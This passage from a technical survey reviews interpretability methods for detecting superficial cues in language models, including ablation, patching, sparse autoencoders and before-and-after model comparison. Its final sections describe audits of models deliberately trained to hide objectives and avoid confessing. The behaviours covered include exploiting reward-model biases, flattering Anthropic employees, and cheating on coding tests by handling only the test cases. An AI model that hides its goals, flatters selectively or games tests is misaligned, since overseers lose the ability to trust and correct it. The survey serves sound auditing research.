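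That second mechanism can hide part of an ablation's effect even when no backup component compensates. Suppose earlier layers give a word a score of 10 and a late layer removes 40 percent of it, which leaves 6. If an ablation cuts the 10 to 5, the late layer removes only 2, which leaves 3. The output falls by 3 points, although the ablated component contributed 5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this kind of compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from text to text, so multiplying every measured effect by the same factor won't correct for it.

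Similar adjustments also happen without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighboring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added, especially in the first two-thirds of the model. This correction grows and shrinks with the previous layer's contribution. Ablating a layer in these models therefore also changes the correction that follows, and the output shows only the combined effect.

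### When removal changes too much

A large effect can mislead because the altered activations may be unlike any that the model produces on real texts. The damage then comes from the unusual values rather than the loss of the cue. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, address one source of this damage by replacing a component's output with the constant that hurts the model's performance least. For a component that normally outputs about 10, this would avoid the needless damage from setting it to 0.

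Patching can also push activations outside their normal range, even though it uses activations from real texts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple geometric example. Suppose all normal activations lie within a circle of radius 1 around (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from the center. The paper also reports that several common intervention methods move the activations of real models outside their normal range.

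A difference between patched and normal activations is harmless if it does not affect later layers, but it matters if the unusual activations trigger a computation that ordinary texts never trigger. Grant and colleagues reduce this risk with a training penalty that keeps patched activations close to normal ones, but the penalty treats harmless and harmful differences alike.

### Dormant pathways

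Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output in exactly the expected way through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three internal numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃.

The signal passes through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always 0. For the input 1, the internal numbers are (1, 0, 1), and for the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Patching from the second run into the first along the direction (1, 1, 0) gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch looks like a complete success, but it left h₃ unchanged and changed the output by using the variation in h₁ to make h₂ nonzero.

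Something similar seems to happen in GPT-2 Small. The model has to complete sentences about two people. In one example, Mary and John go to a store, and John then hands some milk to someone. The right answer is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. The researchers looked for where the model represents the order of the names, both in one MLP layer and in the residual stream. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which searches for the direction along which patching changes the output most effectively. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 percent means that the model came to prefer the wrong name.

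| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| The direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inactive part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The "inactive part" corresponds to h₁, since it can't affect the MLP layer's output by itself. Removing it should make no difference to a genuine representation, but in the MLP layer, removing it eliminated most of the effect. Patching the whole layer did not reduce the preference.

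Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They show that the test would also classify h₃, the correct answer in the simple network, as illusory, because patching from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8 after the inactive part of its direction is removed. They also regard changing 4.2 percent of answers as a failure to find anything, since good directions in their own work changed about 85 percent. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a smaller shift still matters when several components contribute to the same behavior.

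The reply shows that losing most of an effect in this way does not prove an illusion. But the MLP direction is still not good evidence about how GPT-2 handles ordinary sentences, because patching the whole layer had failed to reproduce the effect. Someone who has used optimization to find a direction for a superficial cue can easily run the same comparison.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) made the dispute testable by planting hidden pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test sentences, so they could not contribute to the models' normal answers. DAS still found them on a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the activity of individual neurons in the planted pathway went outside its normal range, 81 to 100 percent of DAS's successful patches worked mainly through that pathway.

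Rejecting patches that move the activations far from normal ones did not work as a safeguard, because on this task the patches that succeeded through a planted pathway were often closer to normal than the genuine ones. A better check keeps later neurons within their normal ranges and measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 at picking out these false successes, where 0.5 is guessing. When the pathway used only normal values in abnormal combinations, the score fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

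In models without planted pathways, this check flagged at most 0.8 percent of successful patches made with standard methods, including copying a component's full activations. That is reassuring about simple patches like those in the actor-name study. But the check caught at most 2.6 percent of the false successes that relied on abnormal combinations, so it could have missed nearly all such cases.

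## Reading a classifier through sparse autoencoder features

Researchers must already suspect a cue before they can patch or erase it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) lets them search without suspecting a particular cue first. They use it to split a model's activations into thousands of features, find which features affect a classifier's output, and then check what those features respond to.

### How an SAE splits an activation

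Single neurons are hard to read because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The SAEs described earlier took apart embeddings of texts, but the same kind of network can also rewrite an activation x as a sum of directions from its dictionary:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is the direction of one feature, fᵢ is how active that feature is on the current text, b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the SAE fails to reproduce. Training minimizes

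‖ε‖ + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + …).

The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes feature activity, so most features are zero on any given text. Suppose x is (3, 4) and b is zero. The features (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce x with activities of 3 and 4, for a total of 7. If the dictionary also contains (0.6, 0.8), that feature alone reproduces x with an activity of 5. Both solutions are exact, but with λ at 0.1 the loss is 0.7 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Training therefore tends to give frequent combinations their own feature.

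Training sparse autoencoders (SAEs) requires no labels. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the activations of Pythia-70M, an open language model with 70 million parameters, using about 2 billion tokens of general text. Each SAE uses 32,768 features to represent activations of 512 numbers. People with a background in machine learning rated how interpretable the features were on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen neurons averaged 32.6, randomly chosen SAE features averaged 52.8, and the SAE features that mattered most in the experiment below averaged 81.5.

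### SHIFT, step by step

Marks and colleagues used these SAEs to correct a biased classifier with SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming). Their data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies in which the task is to identify the person's profession. They trained only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They trained a linear classifier on Pythia's activations, averaged over each biography, and left the language model unchanged.

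1. Estimate how much each SAE feature affects the classifier's error, and keep the features with large effects.
2. Have a person read each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies.

In the first step, the researchers estimated each feature's effect with integrated gradients, because ablating every feature separately would take too long. They applied the method to features instead of words and used zero as the baseline. They then added up each feature's effects over each biography and averaged the totals over biographies. 67 features were above their threshold.

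In the second step, the researchers looked at the general texts that activated each feature most strongly and at the tokens whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they removed it. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant.

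The table gives results in percent on a test set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answers match the person's gender, where 50 means no connection.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
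| 55 SAE features ablated, chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

With retraining, SHIFT came within three points of the classifier trained on balanced data, although it never used a biography of a female professor or a male nurse. Choosing features by reading them worked at least as well as choosing them with gender labels. The procedure was impossible with neurons, because the researchers could interpret almost none of them.

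### An easy cue to recognize

This was a favorable case because the model is tiny by current standards, there were only two professions, and 67 features are few enough to read. Many of the features detect gendered pronouns or names, which anyone can recognize as irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. The training data could not have shown that gender was irrelevant, since it matched the labels as well as profession did. A feature that detects confident wording in a loan application would be much harder to judge.

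The researchers had also created the bias themselves, so they knew about it when they judged the features. SHIFT does not require this knowledge, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works without it. A stricter test would hide the cue from the person judging the features, as Pezeshkpour and colleagues did with the nine students who looked at their highlighted words.

### Automated judges and larger models

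*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) turns SHIFT into a benchmark for comparing SAEs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaces the human judge. It gets five texts that activate a feature and five tokens that the feature promotes, and rates how closely the feature relates to each of several concepts. After the researchers adjusted the instructions, Cohen's kappa between its ratings and human ones was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss connections that people saw.

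Researchers can also run the benchmark without a judge. They train a probe on gender labels and ablate the SAE features that contribute most to it. This takes seconds and makes sense for ranking SAEs. But it tests whether the features separate a known cue from the task, so a high score is no evidence that someone reading the features would have discovered the gender bias.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, made the search for features cheaper. Their method, CircuitLasso, predicts the label y from the SAE features z of a single layer by choosing weights A that minimize

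prediction error(y, A · z) + λ(|A₁| + |A₂| + …).

The penalty sets most weights to zero, and a person picks out the gender features among those with the largest weights. On Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google with about 130 times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, the computation took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. Neither figure includes the time spent reading features. The faster method gives weaker evidence about the classifier, because the weights show which features predict the label in the data, whereas the first step of SHIFT estimates which features affect the classifier.

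Yin and colleagues also ran SHIFT on the larger models. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 24.4 | 4.1 | 23.4 |
| SHIFT | 76.0 | 43.7 | 67.9 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 89.0 | 92.4 | 90.3 |
| CircuitLasso | 75.8 | 50.5 | 69.8 |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 88.7 | 92.9 | 91.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 67.7 | 86.8 | 91.5 |
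| Trained on balanced data | 91.4 | 91.7 | 90.5 |

Retraining was optional on Pythia but essential on the Gemma models. Without it, SHIFT reduced gender accuracy on Gemma 2 2B to 51.6 percent, so little of the bias remained, but profession accuracy was only 72.8 percent. The ablation had apparently upset the balance between the two professions, and retraining restored it.

The concept bottleneck uses no SAE and does about as well on the largest model. It describes each biography only by its similarity to 20 keywords for the task, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a classifier on those similarities. This could be enough for someone who only wants a fair classifier, but unlike the SAE methods, it does not identify the cue that the original classifier used.

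### Whether simpler methods find the same cues

A linear classifier might reveal a cue just as well as an SAE. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that used SAE features with classifiers that used the activations directly, on 113 data sets and mainly with Gemma 2 9B. It tested them with small training sets, unbalanced labels, wrong labels and test texts unlike the training texts. SAE features did not help on average in any of these conditions, and under ordinary conditions the classifiers that used them did better on only 2.2 percent of the data sets.

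The researchers also came across a superficial cue in a data set of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One SAE feature distinguished the two with a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature responded mainly to periods and other punctuation. The researchers then checked how the texts ended and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a period and the human ones in a space.

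They then looked for the same cue without the SAE by running an ordinary linear classifier, trained on the activations, over 2.8 million tokens of general text. The classifier's strongest responses were again to punctuation, so the SAE was convenient but not necessary for finding the cue.

This comparison somewhat favors the linear classifier, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for when they read its results, and because there was a single dominant cue. A linear classifier combines all its cues into one direction, so if it relied on punctuation, length and a few names at once, its strongest examples could be a confusing mixture. An SAE would show the cues as separate features. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and also a practical one, that public websites already offer SAEs with a description of each feature.

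### Features depend on the size of the dictionary

The list of features is less definitive than it looks. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight SAEs, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. They moved features from one SAE to another and checked whether the reconstruction error fell.

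Small SAEs were incomplete. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error, so they contained information it had missed.

Large dictionaries have a different problem, which is that the penalty on activity favors features that combine several concepts. If texts mention three colors and three shapes, six features can describe every colored shape, but each description uses two of them. A larger dictionary can have nine features, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time. To test whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a large one. The second SAE split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity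 and words starting with a capital E.

Such a combination could cause problems for someone looking for cues. A large dictionary might contain a feature for female nurses, which mixes the cue (gender) with the legitimate reason (nursing), so neither keeping nor ablating it would be right. A small dictionary might have no feature for the cue at all. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

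### Features that match the labels by chance

With so many features, the multiple-testing problem from word counts returns. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addresses this with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. Each copy has the same correlations with the other features as the original, but contains no further information about the label. A regression then predicts the label from originals and copies together, and each feature j gets the score

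Wⱼ = |weight of feature j| − |weight of its copy|.

For a useless feature, the original and the copy are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative scores therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method selects the features with W ≥ t, where t is the smallest threshold for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1.

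Enkhbayar applied this method to film reviews, using the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in an SAE for Pythia-70M. It selected 129 features, so at most 11 others had equally strong negative scores. If the method's assumptions hold, on average at most a tenth of the features it selects should be false positives.

The method limits false discoveries but not the number of real associations it misses, so its results don't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75 percent of the features are noise or spurious correlations. The limit on false discoveries is also doubtful here, because the copies are built on the assumption that the features follow a normal distribution. The feature with the third-highest score was active in only 5 percent of the reviews, so its value was zero in the other 95 percent, which is far from a normal distribution. That feature also suggests that rare features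 can be informative, yet choosing the 512 most active features excludes most rare ones.

Knockoffs also test whether a feature is associated with the label, not whether a model relies on it, so their scope is narrower than the paper's title suggests.

### Unknown concepts and preference data

Many of the disappointing results concern concepts that researchers had chosen in advance. In 2025, Peng and colleagues defended SAEs by arguing that they are better suited to discovering unknown concepts. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies. For a known concept, they recommend starting with an ordinary probe, or with a direction in the activations if the aim is to control the output. In one test of making a model answer in a chosen language, such a direction scored 84.5 and SAE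 features scored 42.3, although the two methods used different layers. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers want a reusable list of features for exploring many questions.

The best evidence for this defense comes from the studies of text and preference data discussed earlier. On the headlines, reviews and speeches, SAEs produced nearly twice as many predictive descriptions as the best rival method. This comparison tested discovery directly, unlike Kantamneni and colleagues' accuracy tests.

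In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva and colleagues also found that a small number of readable features accounted for most of what opaque models could predict about people's preferences. The SAE learned features for refusals and talk of sustainability without anyone specifying those topics in advance. Reversing the harmful votes on refusals made the reward model safer without reducing its general performance.

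These SAEs describe the data, but finding out what a particular reward model has learned requires looking at its own activations. Smith and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a 7-billion-parameter reward model, searching for the features that most raised or lowered its scores.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports a more recent attempt with four reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that was found to give higher scores to text with triple spaces. The researchers took pairs of answers that a model had ranked correctly and altered them in three ways. Classifiers then distinguished stable preferences from unstable ones more accurately with SAE features than with raw activations. Better baselines have often erased such advantages, so this result needs a comparison with stronger ones. The classifiers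 predict where a reward model is fragile, but someone would still have to read the features to find out why.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A person reading features can find only the cues that the SAE has captured. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error ε made up 1 to 15 percent of the variation in the activations. SHIFT can estimate how much the error as a whole affects the classifier, but a person cannot interpret the error or identify a cue within it.

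The SAE's reconstruction error can also distort an ablation. Suppose an activation is 10, the SAE reproduces 9 of it, and a feature contributes 2 of the 9. Removing the feature should leave 8. If researchers replace the whole activation with the SAE's edited version, they get 7, because they have also deleted the error of 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend subtracting only the feature's contribution from the original activation, which keeps the error in place.

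SAEs can also miss rare features. An SAE trained on general text is unlikely to learn a feature for a phrase that occurs only in one company's support tickets, even if a classifier fine-tuned on those tickets depends on it. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment with 128 artificial features, in which one training method recovered all of them when its settings matched how often the features occurred, but only 3.9 percent when they did not. With real texts, there is no known list of features to check the results against. Training the SAE on specialized texts helps with rare concepts, but someone has to know which texts to choose.

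A feature may also fail to activate when its concept is present because a more specific feature activates instead. Researchers call this absorption. For example, a feature for women's names might not activate on "Mary" because "Mary" has its own feature. Ablating the general feature would then leave part of the cue in place.

Finally, the description of a feature can be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified references to Italy almost perfectly, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone checking a classifier of professors' biographies would probably keep a feature with that description, and so leave in a preference for Italians. Another feature supposedly detected mentions of living rooms, but it scored 0.99 on English texts and only 0.64 on French ones because it hardly responded to the phrase in other languages.

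Reading a few strongly activating texts won't expose mistakes in a feature's description. Lamsiyah and colleagues suggest using the description to predict whether the feature will respond to new texts, including some that resemble the concept but don't contain it. They also cite experiments in which SAEs trained on language models with random weights sometimes got interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. A feature that looks meaningful therefore may not reflect anything the model has learned.

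Fine-tuning can alter a model's activations, and a dictionary made for the original model may have no features for what is new. This is one reason to train a dictionary on both versions at once. SHIFT avoided the problem by leaving the language model unchanged.

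## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

If fine-tuning taught a model to rely on a cue, the cue should appear in the difference between the original model and the fine-tuned one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, 2025) expect this difference to be limited and easier to interpret than the whole model, because fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than pretraining. Researchers have compared the two models' weights, activations and outputs.

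### Class weights that drift toward a cue

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2026) introduces BEE, a method that names the concepts a classifier has learned to associate with each class. BEE trains a linear classifier on the language model's embeddings and leaves the language model itself unchanged.

1. Embed the name of each class, such as "offensive", and use the result as that class's starting weights.
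2. Train the classifier on the labeled texts. The weights drift from the class name toward whatever helps predict the label.
3. Extract key words and phrases from the training texts.
4. Use Llama 3.1 8B and WordNet, a database of relations between words, to remove phrases related to any class.
5. Embed each remaining phrase c and calculate its score for each class k, w_k · M(c) − min_j w_j · M(c), where w_k is the trained weights of class k, M(c) is the embedding and the minimum is over all classes.
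6. Rank the phrases by score and cut off the list where the curve of scores bends most.

If a phrase has a product of 0.5 with the weights for "offensive" and 0.2 with those for "non-offensive", it scores 0.3 for the first class and 0 for the second.

Steps 3 to 6 depend on a vocabulary of concepts taken from the training texts, so nobody has to guess the cue. But BEE can't identify cues such as length or word overlap, which aren't phrases. Step 4 also uses Llama and WordNet to determine which phrases could be legitimate reasons. The score uses only the final weights, not how they changed during training, so a high score doesn't prove that training created the association.

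On CivilComments, BEE linked "hypocrisy", "troll" and "hate" to offensive comments, and "work" and "talk" to harmless ones. To test whether such concepts matter, the researchers trained classifiers without the groups of comments that go against the known spurious correlations. Adding a penalty that keeps the classes' weights equally close to each concept BEE had found raised worst-group accuracy from 18.6 to 31.3 percent. When random phrases that had passed step 4 replaced those concepts, accuracy reached only 19.1 percent, so BEE's choice of concepts made a difference.

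The researchers also tried BEE on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of notes from chest examinations, where the task was to recognize notes that report no disease. BEE linked "chest examination" and "chest radiograph" to the label "no finding". Notes that report no disease often mention an examination that showed nothing wrong, while notes about a disease usually name it. The classifier chose "no finding" even for an invented sentence in which both the examination and the radiograph revealed disease. Adding "chest examination" to every note raised recall (the share of a class's notes that the classifier recognizes) by 2.1 percent for "no finding" and lowered it by 2.2 percent for "finding". This effect is small, and adding any phrase could have caused part of it.

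The effects on images were much larger. After fine-tuning on the ImageNet photo collection, CLIP, a model that embeds both images and text, recognized every generated picture of a peafowl. When the pictures also contained firefighters, it recognized the peafowl in 5.3 percent of them and classified 93.4 percent as fire trucks. Image networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP also did worse on these pictures, which suggests that the association between firefighters and fire trucks came from ImageNet and not from CLIP's pretraining.

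### Cutting off part of the weight change

Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, work directly with the change in a language model's weights. They split the change in each weight matrix into a sum of simple terms, using a standard calculation called singular value decomposition:

W_after − W_before = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds to one direction u in its output. The terms are ordered by size σ, from largest to smallest. The researchers keep only the largest terms and add them to the original weights, without retraining.

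They measured the gap in accuracy between majority groups, where the cue helps, and minority groups, where it misleads. The table shows how much of this gap disappeared at the best cutoff that lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. FEVER is a fact-checking task, and QQP involves recognizing questions with the same meaning.

| Model | CivilComments | MNLI | FEVER | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 68% | 41% | 42% | 45% |
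| Gemma 3 1B | 42% | 23% | 34% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60% | 45% | 44% | 38% |

On CivilComments, keeping the smallest terms or a random selection worked less well, so the order of the terms matters. But the best cutoffs kept only 5 to 20 percent of the terms, so the "tail" was most of the update. Some of the improvement may come from moving the model back toward its original state, and Sun and Troitskii acknowledge they can't separate the two effects. They also needed examples labeled by group to find the best cutoff, although the truncation itself doesn't use group labels.

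The method doesn't identify the cue it removes. The researchers measured its effect on a cue they already knew about in each data set. The discarded terms could include other cues or useful knowledge, and the researchers leave studying these terms directly to future work.

The unwanted feature can also be in the largest term rather than the tail, as Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) find in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They use LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources because it restricts the weight change to a small number of terms. They prove that the largest term approximates the unwanted feature if the feature pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, the task is varied, and the link between the feature and the task is unlikely under the pretrained model.

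In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then repeated the training but prevented the weights from changing along the largest term. This time the model did not give the harmful answers, and it kept 98 percent of its performance on the coding task.

The two findings don't directly contradict each other. The cues in Sun and Troitskii's experiments occur in only some examples, and they found no useful tail in LoRA updates. But a term's size alone is not enough to tell whether it contains a superficial cue.

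### Features that only the fine-tuned model has

To compare activations, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on both models at once. Each feature i has one activity fᵢ for a given text but a separate direction in each model:

before ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …  
after ≈ f₁d′₁ + f₂d′₂ + …

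If dᵢ is close to zero and d′ᵢ is not, fine-tuning may have introduced the feature. In a million-feature crosscoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, between 4,000 and 5,000 features belonged only to the fine-tuned model, and about as many belonged only to the original. Lindsey and colleagues could not readily interpret most of these features. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and respond to several unrelated things.

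Some features that look new also exist in the original model. The crosscoder's training penalizes the length of each direction, so leaving out a weak feature can give a lower loss than representing it. Suppose a feature with an activity of 1 contributes 0.1 to the original model's activation. Leaving it out adds a squared error of 0.01 to the loss, but with a penalty of 0.2 per unit of length, representing it fully adds 0.02. The crosscoder therefore sets the feature's direction in the original model to zero, and the feature appears to be new. A feature can also wrongly appear new if the crosscoder represents a concept with one feature in the fine-tuned model and a combination of others in the original.

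Minder and colleagues found both problems in Gemma 2 2B. They largely avoided them by training without the penalty and keeping only a limited number of the most active features. The resulting features included ones for false information, personal questions and several reasons for refusing a request. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders also struggle when fine-tuning changes only a narrow behavior. Its version prioritizes directions that differ between the models, and it isolated the relevant features in tests on 10 fine-tuned models.

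### Traces in unrelated text

A much simpler comparison can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. They translated each average into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", and when an average was added, the model answered a request for a joke with text about baking.

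The researchers gave these results to an AI agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The 33 test models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters. When it could ask the models up to five questions, the agent identified the broad purpose for 91 percent of them. An agent without the activation differences did so for only 39 percent, even with 50 questions.

An obvious objection is that the test models had unusually uniform training data. If every example is about cakes, the model can reduce its error by always being ready to talk about cakes, even when it reads something else. The researchers tested this explanation in three ways:

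- They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the original model's values. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts became worse in all three models tested, while predictions of unrelated text improved in two of them. This is what one would expect if the trace were a form of overfitting.
- They mixed unrelated texts into the training data. Adding one for every ten fine-tuning texts made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for identifying the broad purpose. Some models also learned the false facts less well, however, so dilution did not only remove the trace.
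- They examined models fine-tuned for general chat, which left little or no trace. Fine-tuning for a specialized field left a weaker but partly detectable one.

The objection is therefore largely correct, though it matters less for a classifier fine-tuned only on a company's support tickets, since those data really are narrow. Even then, the trace would probably show that the texts are support tickets, but not which words the classifier uses to sort them. This is because averaging over unrelated text brings out what the training examples have in common, not the superficial cues that distinguish one label from another.

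*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, then identifies the tokens recorded most often. It found more relevant tokens than activation differences did, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as fine-tuning text.

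Comparing only the models' written answers is easier still, but it misses anything the answers don't show. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a model fine-tuned to assume that its user is female. They gave 1,000 real user prompts to this model and the original, then compared the answers, once with a language model and once with a sparse autoencoder. Neither method revealed the assumption, because it never appeared in the answers.

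### Blind audits

In a blind audit, investigators try to discover what fine-tuning taught a model without being told what to look for. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an audit in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They taught a model about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and trained it to conceal that it was exploiting them. Three of the four teams discovered the hidden objective.

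Kocher and colleagues later applied their token comparison to an open replication of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The top tokens included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language involved in one of the biases. They found tokens related to at least a third of the biases. But they matched the tokens to a list of known biases, which is much easier than discovering a bias. For example, they matched "math" to a supposed preference for answers that reassure users that math can be difficult. An investigator who saw only the token would have little chance of guessing that preference.

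In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made such audits repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, using two ways of teaching the behavior and two ways of training the model not to reveal it. The agent could always chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. It succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

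| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Many automatically written prompts that make the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written first words for the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

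The three best tools need no access to activations. They worked because another language model wrote varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat. SAEs and other tools that use activations helped with some models, but they lowered the success rate by almost 4 points on average for those trained more strongly against confessing.

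In one hidden behavior, which closely resembles reliance on a superficial cue, the model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely exposed this, and no tool that used activations helped. But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behavior in 29 of 32 runs on models with the weaker training against confessing.

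An agent can have useful evidence and still reach the wrong answer. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE revealed features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding and usually missed the cheating. None of the tools in this benchmark compared the fine-tuned model with the original, so we can't tell from the success rates how much such a comparison would help.

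### Old cues put to new use

The main weakness of before-and-after comparison is that it can miss a cue if fine-tuning changes little about how the model uses it. A pretrained model already represents the word "never", so fine-tuning can make it a superficial cue just by strengthening its connection to "contradiction", which may not produce a new feature. If the pretrained model already made this connection, even less has to change. Suppose "never" raised the log odds of contradiction by 3 before fine-tuning and by 3.2 afterward. The difference of 0.2 would be easy to overlook, although the fine-tuned model relies heavily on the word.

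Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet before and after fine-tuning. Most features that the two models shared had nearly the same direction in each, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate this in depth. A search limited to features exclusive to the fine-tuned model would miss these features.

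The proof by Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also excludes cues whose associations the model learned in pretraining, since these would change the weights only slightly during fine-tuning. BEE can detect these inherited associations because it scores phrases by the final weights. However, it can't determine whether an association came from pretraining or fine-tuning, which Păduraru and colleagues regard as an open problem.

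Another option is to apply one SAE to both models and look for old features that become active in new contexts. That would still miss "never" if its feature responded to the same sentences before and after fine-tuning. To detect the change, one would have to ablate the feature in both models and compare the effects on their answers.

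## Telling a superficial cue from a legitimate reason

Suppose an investigator has shown that an NLI model relies on the word "not", or that a reward model gives more points to longer answers. Whether this is a fault depends on what the task is supposed to measure, and researchers disagree about how to decide that.

### Should any single word predict the label?

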